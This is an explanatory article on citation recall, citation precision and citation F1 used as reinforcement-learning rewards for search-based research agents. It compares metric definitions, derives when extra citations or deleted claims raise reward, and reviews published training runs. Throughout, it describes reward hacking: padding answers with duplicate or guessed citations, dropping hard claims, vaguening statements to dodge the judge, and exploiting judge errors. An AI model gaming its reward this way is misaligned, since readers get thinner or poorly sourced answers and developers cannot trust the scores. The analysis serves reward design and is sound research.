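# Citation recall and citation precision as training rewards, and the incentive to over-cite

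## What citation recall and citation precision measure

Citation recall is the share of sentences or claims in an answer whose cited sources together support them. Citation precision is the share of the answer's citations that count as helping to support the sentence they are attached to. Researchers devised both scores to evaluate finished answers, but developers now also use them as rewards to train the systems that write the answers. The exact definitions matter more in training because they determine whether an extra citation raises the reward, lowers it or leaves it unchanged.

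### Agents, judges and rewards

The systems discussed here are research agents, which are language models with search tools. *DR Tulu* (Shao, Asai and colleagues, 2025) describes such an agent as a loop in which the model can write out its reasoning, call a search tool, write the final answer, or mark a claim in that answer with a citation. Tool results are added to the text the model works from, and the loop runs until the model produces its answer. The result is a report with citations that link statements to a web page, a paper or a short snippet of either.

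Checking such a report by hand is slow and expensive, so most checks use a support judge, a second model that classifies whether a source supports a sentence. Some support judges are entailment classifiers, small models that only classify whether one text follows from another. Others are general language models with written instructions, which vary in strictness. The prompt in *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026) allows the top rating when the source supports "most information" in the statement. *MedCite* (2025) gives its human annotators much stricter guidelines for medical answers, which reserve full support for sources that directly address every key term. Under these guidelines, an abstract about a class of treatments may only partially support a sentence about one treatment in that class.

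Training usually involves reinforcement learning. In each round, the model being trained, called the policy, generates answers, and a scoring function gives each answer a number, called the reward. The training algorithm then adjusts the policy to make answers like the high-scoring ones more likely.

*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), now a common training algorithm. GRPO samples several answers to one question and compares each answer's reward with the group's average. *DeepDiver* (2025) explains that answers above the average get a positive signal and answers below it get a negative one. The version in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) also divides each difference from the average by the group's standard deviation, so four answers with rewards of 0.70, 0.70, 0.70 and 0.72 produce the same signals as four with 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.9.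 A small citation bonus can therefore steer training whenever the sampled answers would otherwise receive equal rewards.

In best-of-N sampling, a simpler procedure, the system writes N answers and keeps the one with the highest score. That answer can go to the user or become an example for further training, in which case the procedure is usually called rejection sampling. All of these methods risk reward hacking, which Shao and colleagues describe as a model exploiting the judge's biases instead of learning the behavior that the reward was meant to encourage. In one of their examples, a model can raise its citation precision by copying retrieved text word for word.

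### The ALCE definitions

Much of the later work takes its definitions from ALCE, a benchmark introduced in *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations* (Gao, Yen and colleagues, 2023). ALCE draws 1,000 questions from each of three datasets and splits the source documents into 100-word passages. It treats each sentence of an answer as one statement, which may cite at most three passages. To judge support, it uses TRUE, an entailment classifier with 11 billion parameters that outputs 1 if the first text entails the second and 0 otherwise.

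To measure citation recall, ALCE joins all the passages that a sentence cites and gives this pooled evidence to the judge as a single text. The sentence scores 1 if it has at least one citation and the pooled evidence entails it, and 0 otherwise. The answer's citation recall is the average score of its sentences.

Citation precision works one citation at a time and turns on a test for irrelevance. A citation is irrelevant if two things are both true:

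- the passage does not support the sentence by itself, and
- the sentence's other citations still support it after that passage is removed.

A citation scores 1 if it passes this test and its sentence has a recall of 1. The answer's citation precision is the average score of all its citations. If the cited passages together don't fully support a sentence, every citation on that sentence scores 0, including one that supports most of it.

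A second source that fully supports the sentence on its own always passes the test. Gao and colleagues deliberately did not require the smallest sufficient set of citations. They argue that human writers often cite redundant sources to add credibility, and that readers may welcome several sources for a critical claim such as medical advice.

Later papers tend to shorten this rule in ways that change it. Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Training Language Models to Generate Text with Citations via Fine-grained Rewards*, build their reward from ALCE's evaluation functions but describe the precision check as testing whether each passage is "necessary" to entail the sentence. *Learning Fine-Grained Grounded Citations for Attributed Large Language Models* (2024) describes it as testing whether each citation supports its statement. A source that supports the sentence but is redundant fails the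 first test and passes the second. Readers therefore need the code or the formula to know what a trained agent was rewarded for, since the one-line summary may not match it.

Gao and colleagues report that ALCE's automatic judge matches human annotations more often on citation recall (85.1% accuracy) than on citation precision (77.6%). Of the citations that the judge flagged as irrelevant, the annotators agreed on only 66.1%. Gao and colleagues attribute the gap to the classifier, which cannot recognize partial support. Part of the gap also comes from the definitions, because the annotators credited any citation that at least partially supported a fully supported sentence, and the automatic test is stricter. A penalty based on this test would fall on many citations that a human reader would accept.

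The denominator of citation recall is the set of sentences that the system wrote, so citation recall does not fall when a report leaves out something important. An answer consisting of one well-sourced sentence has a citation recall of 100%, however much it omits. Readers may expect otherwise because recall in information retrieval means the share of the relevant items that a search found.

Gao and colleagues demonstrated this with a deliberate shortcut. For each question in ASQA, a set of ambiguous factual questions, they used the first two sentences of the top-ranked passage as the whole answer and cited that passage. Citation recall and citation precision were both 98.7%. The answers contained only 18.9% of the correct short answers, compared with 40.4% for ChatGPT's ordinary answers, whose citation recall was 73.6%. The shortcut is detectable in ALCE because correctness is scored separately.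 A training reward needs a similar component, here called a coverage term, that rewards content the answer ought to contain, regardless of its citations. Huang and colleagues include one that adds a fixed amount for each listed key fact the answer contains and subtracts the same amount for each one it lacks.

The meaning of "recall" can change even within a single paper. *Cite Pretrain* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses the term in ALCE's sense for long answers. For short answers, where one document is known to be the right source, it uses "recall" to mean whether that document appears among the citations.

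### Which citations count

Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023), in *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, defined the same two terms at about the same time, for an audit with human judges. Their citation recall is close to ALCE's but leaves out sentences that need no verification. For citation precision, the judges rate whether each citation supports its sentence fully, partially or not at all. A citation that fully supports its sentence always counts as correct. One that partially supports it counts only if the sentence's citations together fully support the sentence and none of them does so alone.

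The two definitions differ mainly in how they treat partial support. Liu and colleagues use the sentence "Health benefits of cycling include improved cardiovascular health and lowered cholesterol levels", with one source for each benefit. Each source supports only part of the sentence, but both count under either definition. If a second source on cardiovascular health is added, all three citations count under the rule of Liu and colleagues, and precision is 3/3. Under ALCE's rule, neither cardiovascular source counts, because neither supports the whole sentence alone and the sentence is still fully supported if either one is removed. Only the cholesterol source counts, and precision drops to 1/3. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their test wrongly penalizes this kind of partial support. They kept the test because they knew of no model that could detect partial support reliably, and ChatGPT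 did poorly when they tried it.

The rules also differ in how they treat sources that duplicate each other's support. Suppose a sentence cites three sources. The first two each fully support it, and the third is unrelated.

- ALCE's rule gives 2/3. The first two sources each support the sentence alone. The third does not, and the sentence remains supported without it.
- Judging the pooled evidence for relevance gives 1. The joined text contains two good sources, so it is relevant to the sentence, and the unrelated source disappears into it. The reward in *DR Tulu* takes this approach.
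- Requiring that the removal of a citation break the support gives 0/3. Take away the first source and the second still supports the sentence; take away the second and the first does. Removing the third changes nothing.

Whether a duplicate citation is penalized depends on the rule. ALCE's rule penalizes an unrelated source but not a duplicate, and pooled relevance penalizes neither. The removal rule penalizes a duplicate heavily, because once a second good source is added, neither source gets credit.

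Benchmarks use different variants of these measures. Wonnink's master's thesis, *Improving Completeness in Deep Research Agents through Targeted Enrichment* (2026), compares two that both report "citation precision". According to the thesis, ScholarQABench applies a removal test and counts only necessary citations, whereas DeepResearchGym has a language model grade each citation 0, 0.5 or 1 for support and averages the grades. The table below applies all five rules to the two examples, assuming a judge that makes no mistakes.

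| Rule for citation precision | Two full supporters and one unrelated source | Two sources on cardiovascular health, one on cholesterol |
|---|---|---|
| ALCE | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| Liu and colleagues | 2/3 | 3/3 |
| Relevance of pooled evidence | 1 | 1 |
| Removal must break the support | 0/3 | 1/3 |
| Average graded support | 2/3 | 1/2 |

Differences of this size also occur on real outputs, so a precision figure means little unless the reader knows which rule produced it. *On the Capacity of Citation Generation by Large Language Models* (2024) scores the same systems with ALCE's metric and with its own. For gpt-3.5-turbo with example answers and a refinement step, citation precision is 39.54% under ALCE's metric and 72.33% under the paper's, while citation recall only changes from 23.69% to 26.11%.

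Many papers combine the two scores into citation F1, their harmonic mean: 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). The harmonic mean stays close to the lower score, so perfect recall cannot make up for very poor precision. With recall at 1 and precision at 0.2, F1 is only 0.33. But F1 does not show which score is higher, so two systems with mid-range scores can cite differently and get nearly the same F1. *A Library of LLM Intrinsics for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) reports a test in which Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct wrote answers with citations, and a smaller model then supplied new citations for the same answers. Their F1 scores were 59.7 and 59.8, but the large model had higher recall (61.4 against 54.8) and the small one had higher precision (65.9 against 58.1). A reward based on F1 alone would be almost the same for both.

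### Which statements count

Both original definitions use the sentence as the unit, mainly because sentences are easy to separate. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that a sentence may contain several claims that a reader could check independently, as in "Cups can be made of glass or plastic" with a citation after each material. They also note that it is often unclear which statements a citation covers, since a marker that follows two statements might apply to both or only to the last.

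Citation recall can differ depending on whether it is scored by sentence or by claim, because a sentence counts as supported only if all of it is supported. If one sentence states three facts and only two have good sources, its citation recall is 0. If the same facts are written as three sentences with the same sources, citation recall is 2/3. Scoring by claim removes this dependence on how facts are divided into sentences, but it needs another model to extract the claims, and that model's errors affect the score.

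A finer approach scores citations by their position within the sentence. *ALiiCE* (Xu, Gao and colleagues, 2024) uses a sentence's grammatical structure to break it into atomic claims, then assesses the citations against those claims. Xu and colleagues found that models at the time still struggled to place citations this precisely.

The amount of text that counts as a source also varies. ALCE uses 100-word passages, partly because people can verify them easily, while the commercial search engines of 2023 cited entire web pages. *MedCite* instructs its annotators to read only the abstract of a cited medical article, so a citation fails if the supporting sentence appears only in the body of the article.

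Metrics differ on which sentences need a citation. ALCE treats every sentence as needing one, because almost all the sentences in its outputs carry information. Liu and colleagues exclude questions to the user and the system's remarks about itself, but require a source for every statement about the outside world, even "The Pope is Catholic", because what is obvious to one reader may not be to another. In *DR Tulu*, a language model decides whether each uncited claim needs a citation, and those that don't get full marks for recall. According to Wonnink, ScholarQABench counts only sentences of more than 50 characters. DeepResearchGym counts only the factual claims that a language model extracts, and its "recall" measures whether each claim has a citation, not whether the source supports it.

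These choices can change the score as much as the citations do. For example, a four-sentence answer might contain two well-supported sentences, one factual sentence with no source, and a disclaimer that the system cannot give legal advice. ALCE puts its citation recall at 2/4. Liu and colleagues exclude the disclaimer and get 2/3. If the disclaimer is extracted as a claim and judged to need no source, *DR Tulu* counts it as a success, and the average recall is 3/4.

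## What each reward formula pays for one more citation

Whether one more citation raises an agent's reward depends on the formula and on the probability q that the support judge accepts the citation. The citation raises the expected reward if q is above the formula's break-even probability and lowers the expected reward if q is below it. The break-even values below are derived from the formulas, not measured in trained agents. An agent does not need to know q or calculate anything, because reinforcement learning makes citations of a given kind more common if they raise the reward on average.

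All the derivations use the same example. An answer has ten sentences; seven have one correct citation each and three have none. Citation recall is 7/10, citation precision is 7/7, and citation F1 is 14/17, or 0.824. The agent has found a possible source for one of the uncited sentences and must decide whether to cite it. The derivations initially assume that each correct citation supports one sentence, the judge makes no mistakes, and the reward has no other parts.

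### Recall alone and precision alone

If citation recall is the whole reward, a citation that succeeds raises the reward from 0.7 to 0.8, and one that fails leaves it at 0.7. If q is the probability of success, the expected gain is q/10, so the break-even probability is zero. To maximize this reward, the agent should attach a citation to every sentence, even when the match is poor.

Recall can also reward adding a second citation to a sentence that already has one. Suppose the first source has an 80% chance of supporting the sentence and a second, independent source has a 50% chance. The judge reads the sources together, so the sentence passes if either one supports it, and its chance of passing rises to 90%. A third source with a 50% chance raises it to 95%. Each added citation raises the chance by less than the one before, but never lowers it.

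Developers of agents that call software tools face a similar problem. In *One Policy Is Enough*, Dariani, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a model to answer chemistry questions that need 3.15 tool calls on average. They note that an F1 reward discourages the shortcut of calling every available tool, and they list "tool spamming" among the failures that different reward designs cause. One of their F1 rewards treats the calls as a list rather than a set, so a repeated call lowers precision.

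Rewarding citation precision alone has the opposite effect. Adding the citation lowers expected precision from 1 to (7 + q)/8, unless q is 1. More generally, a citation raises expected precision only if q is above the current precision. Leaving a sentence uncited doesn't lower precision, so the agent does best to cite only where it is certain. For example, an answer with one correct citation and nine uncited sentences has a precision of 1.

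### Citation F1

Let n be the number of sentences, m the number of citations and T the number of correct citations. Recall is then T/n and precision is T/m, and their harmonic mean simplifies to:

F1 = 2T / (n + m)

One more citation always adds 1 to m, and it adds 1 to T with probability q. The expected F1 becomes 2(T + q)/(n + m + 1), so it rises if q is greater than T/(n + m), which is half the current F1. In the example, the break-even probability is 7/17, or 0.41. If the citation adds 1 to T, F1 rises to 16/18 (0.889). Otherwise, it falls to 14/18 (0.778).

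*Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score* (Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy, 2014) derives the same threshold for classifiers that estimate each item's probability of being positive. If the estimates are calibrated, meaning for example that 30% of the items rated at 30% really are positive, the classifier maximizes F1 by labeling an item positive when its probability exceeds half of the best F1 the classifier can achieve. F1 cannot exceed 1, so the threshold cannot exceed 0.5, and under an F1 reward a citation never has to be more likely right than wrong to be worth including.

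Lipton and colleagues' result uses the best achievable F1, while the derivation above uses the current F1. The difference matters when the agent has several candidates. Suppose it has sources for two of the bare sentences, with chances of 0.9 and 0.42. By itself, the weaker source is just above the break-even of 0.41. But adding the stronger source first raises the expected F1 to 0.878 and the break-even to 0.44, so adding the weaker source would then lower the expected F1. The agent should therefore add its best candidates first and stop when the next one is below the break-even. *Optimizing F-measure* (2012) credits Lewis (1995) with the general rule that, for independent items, the best choice always consists of the most probable ones, up to some cutoff.

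Because the break-even probability rises with F1, a weaker agent is rewarded for less likely guesses. Suppose another ten-sentence answer has five citations, three of them correct. Its F1 is 0.4, so its break-even is 0.2. If the agent adds a citation with a 30% chance of being correct to each of the five uncited sentences, its expected F1 rises to 0.45. Expected recall rises from 0.3 to 0.45, while expected precision falls from 0.6 to 0.45, and the expected number of wrong citations rises from two to 5.5. The agent in the main example, with an F1 of 0.824, would lose reward by making the same guesses.

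In the extreme case, the agent cannot tell good sources from bad ones. Lipton and colleagues prove that a classifier with no information maximizes expected F1 by labeling every item positive, even if positives are rare. For citations, if every sentence has the same chance q and the agent cites k of them, its expected F1 is 2kq/(n + k), which rises with k until every sentence has a citation. They illustrate the problem with medical articles and a vocabulary of 26,853 subject labels. When the features that predict a rare label are lost, the threshold that maximizes an F1 averaged over labels makes the classifier apply that label frequently, which they call "far from desirable".

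A developer can move the break-even by weighting recall and precision unequally, usually with F-beta. This weighted harmonic mean gives more weight to recall when beta is above 1 and to precision when beta is below 1. With one citation per supported sentence, F-beta equals (1 + beta²)T / (beta² × n + m), and the same steps as before give a break-even of F-beta/(1 + beta²). In the example, the break-even is 0.15 for a beta of 2 and 0.74 for a beta of 0.5. F-beta approaches precision alone as beta approaches zero, and recall alone as beta grows.

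*Optimizing Pseudo-Linear Performance Measures* (Puthiya Parambath, Usunier and Grandvalet, 2015) derives the equivalent threshold for classifiers by showing that maximizing F-beta amounts to minimizing a weighted sum of errors. Each missed positive has weight 1 + beta² − F and each false positive has weight F, where F is the best achievable score. The proof also covers finite samples. *Calibrated Surrogate Maximization of Linear-fractional Utility in Binary Classification* (2019) gives the same condition in its most direct form, comparing (1 + beta²) times an item's probability with F-beta.

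All of this assumes one F1 for the whole answer. Some rewards, including that of Shao and colleagues, calculate an F1 for each claim and average the results. An uncited claim that needs a source then has a recall of 0 and an F1 of 0, so adding a bad citation cannot lower its score. The break-even drops to zero, as with recall alone. Two rewards called "citation F1" can therefore reward guessing very differently.

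### Sums and averages

Recall, precision and F1 are proportions, so they cannot exceed 1. Other rewards add up points. Huang and colleagues add a fixed amount, w2, for each sentence its citations support and subtract w2 for each sentence they don't. They also add w3 for each citation that counts as relevant and subtract w3 for each one that doesn't. Both weights are 0.2 in their main experiments.

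Under this scheme, a sentence without a citation subtracts w2 from the reward. Citing it adds w2 + w3 if the citation succeeds and subtracts w2 + w3 if it fails. Citing is better on average if q is greater than w3/(2(w2 + w3)), which is 1/4 when the weights are equal. In the example, the citation part of the reward starts at 2.2, rises to 2.8 after a success and falls to 2.0 after a failure. Unlike the F1 threshold, the break-even of 1/4 doesn't depend on the quality of the rest of the answer.

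Sums and averages differ more sharply on duplicates, which the derivations have so far excluded. The appendix of Huang and colleagues uses ALCE's rule, so a second source that fully supports a sentence by itself counts as relevant and earns another 0.2. Adding two such duplicates to each of the seven supported sentences would raise the reward by 2.8, from 2.2 to 5.0, without supporting any more sentences. Citation F1 would stay at 0.824, because precision would remain 1 and recall wouldn't change.

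If the reward instead counted only necessary citations, as the paper's main-text summary suggests, neither the original source nor its duplicate would count. The sentence's reward would then be 0.2 for recall minus 0.4 for precision, so adding the duplicate would lower the reward by 0.6 instead of raising it by 0.2.

Averages can still reward padding when some existing citations are wrong. Every citation in the example is correct, but suppose the agent had also put wrong citations on the three remaining sentences, so that recall, precision and F1 were all 0.7. Adding one full duplicate to each supported sentence would make 14 of 17 citations correct and raise F1 to 0.76. Because recall stays at 0.7, F1 cannot rise above 0.824 however many duplicates the agent adds. A sum has no such limit in principle, though practical constraints can impose one. Huang and colleagues, for example, gave their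 model five retrieved passages per question and capped its answers at 200 tokens.

A new sentence with a correct citation adds 0.4 to the sum however long the report is. In the example, the same sentence raises F1 from 0.824 to 0.842 (16/19), but the gain would be much smaller in a longer report with the same recall and precision.

### Leaving the claim out

The agent can also delete its uncited sentence. Recall then becomes 7/9 and F1 becomes 14/16, or 0.875, compared with 0.824 if the sentence stays uncited. Citing beats deleting only if 2(7 + q)/18 is greater than 0.875, which requires q to be greater than 0.875. If a source has an 80% chance of supporting the sentence, the agent would do better to delete the sentence than to cite the source, even though 80% is well above the 0.41 at which citing breaks even with leaving the sentence uncited.

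Recall gives an agent a reason to delete claims because its denominator is the number of sentences the agent wrote. When recall is the whole reward, deleting an uncited sentence raises the score from 7/10 to 7/9, or 0.778, and citing the sentence is better only if q is above 0.778. Precision penalizes bad citations, but it alone gives no reason to delete a claim. Deleting an uncited sentence leaves precision at 7/7, and an agent with a doubtful citation can remove the citation and keep the sentence.

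Precision adds to the pressure to delete because it makes a doubtful citation riskier. The value of q above which citing beats deleting therefore rises from 0.778 under recall to 0.875 under F1. The table gives both break-even probabilities for one bare sentence in the example. For recall, F1 and the other F-beta scores, the value in the last column equals the answer's score after the deletion.

| Reward | q above which citing beats leaving the sentence bare | q above which citing beats deleting it |
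|---|---|---|
| Citation recall | 0 | 0.78 |
| F1 for each claim, averaged | 0 | 0.78 |
| F-beta with a beta of 2 | 0.15 | 0.81 |
| Sum with equal weights | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Citation F1 | 0.41 | 0.875 |
| F-beta with a beta of 0.5 | 0.74 | 0.95 |
| Citation precision | 1 | 1 |

A research agent chooses how many sentences to write, so it controls the denominator of its own score. In the setting of Lipton and colleagues, the data determine how many items are actually positive, so a classifier cannot improve its recall by removing the difficult ones.

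Deleting more sentences after the first continues to raise F1. Removing all three uncited sentences gives a perfect F1 but loses 30% of the content. If every remaining sentence has one citation, the expected F1 is the average probability that a citation supports its sentence, so it is highest when only the sentence most likely to be supported is kept. The copied two-sentence answers that Gao and colleagues tested come close to this optimum. A summed reward does not create this incentive to shorten the answer, because every sentence whose citation is more likely than not to support it raises the expected total.

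When the judge also decides which claims need a source, as in the reward of Shao and colleagues, the agent can reword a sentence instead of adding a citation. Replacing a specific finding with a remark so general that the judge marks it as needing no source would raise recall from 0.7 to 0.8 without risking a bad citation.

A share can also rise because the agent adds easy claims. Under F1, a new sentence with its own citation raises the reward if q is above the current F1, so adding well-documented background material nearly always raises it. The formula doesn't determine whether a trained agent will add easy claims or drop hard ones, and studies of a related reward, for factual accuracy, have found both. As an example of the latter, *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that models commonly learned to avoid errors by giving overly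 brief or uninformative answers.

In *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025), by contrast, a reward for factual precision alone raised precision by 24.7 percentage points and also increased the number of supported facts. The trained model's answers won only 43.5% of comparisons with the original model's, which the paper attributes partly to less relevant facts. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026) finds that FACTGRPO, a reward based on the numbers of supported and total claims, rises with the number of true but irrelevant claims. None of these experiments rewarded citations, but they show that a model can raise this kind of ratio either by making fewer claims or by adding supported ones.

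### What a coverage term changes

With a coverage term, deleting an unsupported sentence can lower the reward. In the one that Huang and colleagues use, each key fact adds 0.2 if present and subtracts 0.2 if missing, so deleting a sentence that holds one lowers the reward by 0.4. Deleting it also removes the 0.2 penalty for an unsupported sentence, which leaves a net loss of 0.2, so the agent does better to keep the sentence even if it has no source. If w1 is the weight on key facts and w2 the weight on supported sentences, this holds whenever w1 is more than half of w2.

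The same approach works with F1. Suppose the reward is F1 plus a weight times the share of ten key facts that the answer contains, and the uncited sentence contains one of them. Deleting the sentence raises F1 by 0.051 and lowers the share by 0.1, so deletion reduces the reward at any weight above about 0.51. The remaining options are to cite the sentence or leave it uncited, and the break-even between them is again 0.41.

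The coverage term protects only the facts on the list. For ELI5, a set of open-ended questions, Huang and colleagues use three key facts per question, which a language model extracts from a single reference answer. They acknowledge that these facts may not cover the whole reference answer. If each fact takes one sentence, the coverage term could leave seven sentences of a ten-sentence answer unprotected.

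Their rule for QAMPARI, a set of questions whose answers are lists, is weaker in another way. It stops penalizing missing items once the answer contains five correct ones, on the reasoning that users may not usually want the whole list. From the sixth correct item on, deleting an uncited one loses 0.2 for coverage and gains 0.2 for citation recall, so the agent has no reason to keep or drop it.

Counting claims is simpler than listing what an answer should contain, but it also rewards filler. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* tested a much larger weight on detail. The resulting model made 88% more factual claims than the original model, and its precision was 22 points higher, but its answers won only 45.7% of comparisons. *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* instead compares the number of claims with the number in a baseline answer and caps the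 score at 1, so claims beyond the baseline number don't raise it. This removes the incentive to keep adding claims, but it doesn't distinguish important claims from trivial ones.

A genuine coverage term doesn't penalize unnecessary material. *Eat Your Precision* (2026) reports reward hacking when training uses rubrics (lists of criteria that an answer should meet) and the reward measures only recall of those criteria. To address this, it adds a precision score that requires each unit of the answer to be necessary and factually correct.

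### When the judge makes mistakes

The reward depends on the judge's decision, so q is the chance that the judge accepts the citation, which may differ from the chance that the source supports the sentence. Gao and colleagues published error rates that give a rough estimate of the difference. Their judge flagged 82.3% of the sentences that human annotators considered insufficiently supported, and 84.2% of the sentences it flagged were in that group. Combined with its overall accuracy of 85.1%, these figures imply that it accepted about 18% of the insufficiently supported sentences and about 87% of the others.

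If p is the true chance that the source supports the sentence, the chance of acceptance is about 0.87p + 0.18(1 − p). In the example, where the chance of acceptance must exceed 0.41, adding the citation raises the expected reward once p is above about 0.34. Under the sum with equal weights, p only has to exceed about 0.1. For an agent with a measured F1 of 0.4, the threshold is 0.03. Below an F1 of about 0.35, the judge's false acceptance rate of 0.18 is already above the break-even chance of acceptance, so adding a citation raises the expected reward even when the source has no chance of supporting the sentence.

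A strict judge has the opposite effect. If it rejects every bad source but accepts only 60% of good ones, the true break-even in the example rises from 0.41 to 0.69. The agent can then lose reward by citing a source that is probably right, and without a coverage term it has even more reason to delete the sentence.

Credit for partial support also changes which citations raise the reward. Suppose the judge gives half a point for a partial match, as in the reward of Shao and colleagues, and the developer uses these grades to compute both recall and precision over the whole answer. The expected grade then replaces q. A source that is certain to support only part of a sentence has an expected grade of 0.5. Half of F1 is never more than 0.5, so adding such a source to an uncited sentence never lowers F1.

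The estimate of 18% comes from ordinary answers, produced without training against the judge. Training makes high-scoring answers more common, including those that score well because the judge wrongly accepts their citations. The false acceptance rate can therefore rise during training, which would lower the true break-even.

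## Rewards used in published training runs, and what the runs recorded

Reward formulas show what an agent could gain by adding or removing citations, but the agent may not discover every such gain in training. Published training runs show some of what models did learn. In an early run from February 2024, Huang and colleagues trained a small model to answer questions from five passages that a search system had already chosen. Two later runs trained research agents that find their own sources and write full reports.

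### Separate rewards for facts, sentences and citations

Huang and colleagues started with LLaMA-2-7B, Meta's open 7-billion-parameter model. With two worked examples in its prompt, the model cited sources for very few of its sentences, and its citation recall on ASQA was 14.12%. Reinforcement learning can only encourage citations that a model sometimes writes, so the team used distillation, fine-tuning the model on cited answers from ChatGPT. This raised citation recall to 74.80% and citation precision to 67.99% before any training with rewards.

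The next stage was rejection sampling, one sentence at a time. At each step, the system wrote two possible next sentences for each of up to eight partial answers, then kept the eight versions with the highest total reward. The best complete answers became training examples. The last stage was reinforcement learning with proximal policy optimization (PPO), an algorithm that can assign a separate reward to each token, the short unit of text a model generates.

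The reward had three parts (key facts, supported sentences and relevant citations), each weighted 0.2. The reward for key facts went to the last token of the answer, the reward for each sentence to its last token, and the reward for each citation to its closing bracket. Training could therefore reinforce a good citation in an otherwise poor answer. A comparison model received rewards only for whole answers. After both training stages, it had a citation recall of 74.86% and a citation precision of 69.37% on ASQA, while the model with separate rewards had 77.83% and 76.33%.

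The table compares the distilled model with the version that had gone through both stages with separate rewards.

| Dataset | Key facts found (%) | Citation recall (%) | Citation precision (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASQA | 35.56 to 40.05 | 74.80 to 77.83 | 67.99 to 76.33 |
| QAMPARI | 17.26 to 16.65 | 18.69 to 19.50 | 18.94 to 20.03 |
| ELI5 | 12.03 to 11.54 | 49.69 to 60.86 | 45.71 to 60.23 |

Citation precision rose more than citation recall on all three datasets. Some of this gain could come from answers that suit TRUE, the support judge that scored both the candidates in rejection sampling and the final test answers. The reinforcement learning stage used a smaller judge to save time. Reinforcement learning alone still raised ASQA citation precision to 72.38% as measured by TRUE, so at least part of the gain holds when the training and test judges differ.

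The results don't show whether the model learned to pad its citations. Both this reward and ALCE's precision score give credit for duplicates of good sources, so padding with them would look like an improvement. The main results don't include citation counts, but the scores imply that the trained model still put several citations on some sentences. Precision on ASQA was still 1.5 points lower than recall after training, which would be impossible if every sentence had at most one citation. The gap was 6.8 points before training, and it could have narrowed because the model wrote fewer irrelevant citations or because it added more good duplicates.

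The fully trained model still produced irrelevant citations. Huang and colleagues inspected 30 of its answers and classified 31.58% of the citation errors as "redundant citations", meaning citations to passages irrelevant to the answer, not duplicates of good sources. Their percentages match a total of 19 errors, of which six were redundant citations and 12 were misreadings of the cited passages. They did not do the same for answers from before training, so this sample does not establish whether irrelevant citations became more or less common.

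In one example, the model explains the spin of particles in quantum mechanics from memory and cites two passages that say nothing about spin states. If the judge rejected both citations, the sentence would lose 0.6 points, compared with 0.2 if it had no citations. The model may have cited them anyway because training had not removed a habit it picked up from ChatGPT, or because the judge had accepted similar citations often enough for the habit to increase the reward on average.

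### Shorter answers on unfamiliar questions

Huang and colleagues also tested the models on ExpertQA, a set of 2,169 specialist questions not used in training. They reported the share of sentences that the citations supported and the total number of sentences. Multiplying the two gives the approximate number of supported sentences.

| Model | Sentences | Share supported (%) | Supported sentences, approximately |
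|---|---|---|---|
| Distilled | 7,293 | 51.33 | 3,740 |
| Reinforcement learning only | 7,322 | 56.15 | 4,110 |
| Rejection sampling only | 7,450 | 63.49 | 4,730 |
| Both | 6,256 | 66.12 | 4,140 |

Rejection sampling raised the share of supported sentences and made the answers slightly longer. Adding reinforcement learning raised the share by another 2.6 points, to the highest of the four models, but the answers had about 1,200 fewer sentences in total and about 590 fewer supported ones. Rejection sampling alone would therefore be better for a reader who wants as much sourced information as possible.

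The missing sentences were probably not mostly errors. Factual accuracy, measured separately, was 83.85% after rejection sampling and 83.78% after rejection sampling followed by reinforcement learning. If reinforcement learning had mainly removed false statements, this figure should have risen. This is only indirect evidence that the model dropped claims, because it rewrote its answers rather than just deleting sentences. Reinforcement learning without rejection sampling also left the number of sentences almost unchanged.

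### Training with part of the reward removed

Huang and colleagues tested the coverage term more directly with an ablation, an experiment that removes one part of a system to see what changes. They trained a separate model for each dataset, using only rejection sampling, and removed either the correctness reward (their coverage term) or both citation rewards.

| Dataset and reward | Key facts found (%) | Citation recall (%) | Citation precision (%) | Length in tokens |
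|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASQA, full reward | 40.24 | 77.65 | 74.96 | 51.34 |
| ASQA, citations only | 39.79 | 79.42 | 75.69 | 55.89 |
| ASQA, correctness only | 41.29 | 49.51 | 67.54 | 56.34 |
| QAMPARI, full reward | 17.48 | 20.62 | 21.65 | 11.24 |
| QAMPARI, citations only | 12.62 | 20.31 | 21.45 | 10.91 |
| QAMPARI, correctness only | 23.12 | 15.99 | 16.73 | 15.29 |
| ELI5, full reward | 11.87 | 61.27 | 56.45 | 83.01 |
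| ELI5, citations only | 11.17 | 62.92 | 58.51 | 84.26 |
| ELI5, correctness only | 13.60 | 41.06 | 43.38 | 88.38 |

The largest loss from removing the correctness reward was on QAMPARI, whose answers are lists. The share of key facts found fell from 17.48% to 12.62%, and the share of listed items that were correct fell from 20.67% to 17.63%. The answers were only 3% shorter, so the model was listing more wrong items rather than simply leaving out difficult ones. Citation recall and precision also fell slightly.

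On ASQA, removing the correctness reward hardly changed the number of key facts but made the answers about 9% longer. This fits a summed reward, under which longer answers score higher when more than half of the sentences pass. Without the correctness reward, answers became longer on ASQA and ELI5, where more than half pass, and slightly shorter on QAMPARI, where only about a fifth do. But the changes on ELI5 and QAMPARI are very small, and each comes from a single trained model.

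Removing the citation rewards had a much larger effect on citation recall. With only the correctness reward, ASQA citation recall was 49.51%, about 20 points below that of the distilled model trained on the same dataset, while citation precision was about five points higher. Uncited sentences would produce this pattern, because they lower recall without affecting precision. Much of the citation rewards' effect probably came from getting the model to cite at all.

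### The citation reward in DR Tulu

Shao and colleagues applied a citation reward to a full research agent, DR Tulu, which they released in November 2025 and presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2026. They started with Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, and trained it on about 16,000 example research sessions using supervised fine-tuning (SFT). They then trained the agent with GRPO for 4,000 steps. Most of the reward came from rubrics specific to each question, and the citation reward was one of several smaller parts.

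To compute the citation reward, the system first splits the report into claims and joins all the snippets cited for each claim. A language model then makes two judgments about this pooled evidence:

- For recall, written r, it scores support for the claim as 1 (full), 0.5 (partial) or 0 (none).
- For precision, written p, it scores the evidence as 1 (relevant) or 0 (irrelevant).

For an uncited claim, p is 1 and r depends on whether the judge labels the claim as needing a source. The claim's score is the F1 of r and p, or 0 when both are 0. The table gives the score for every combination.

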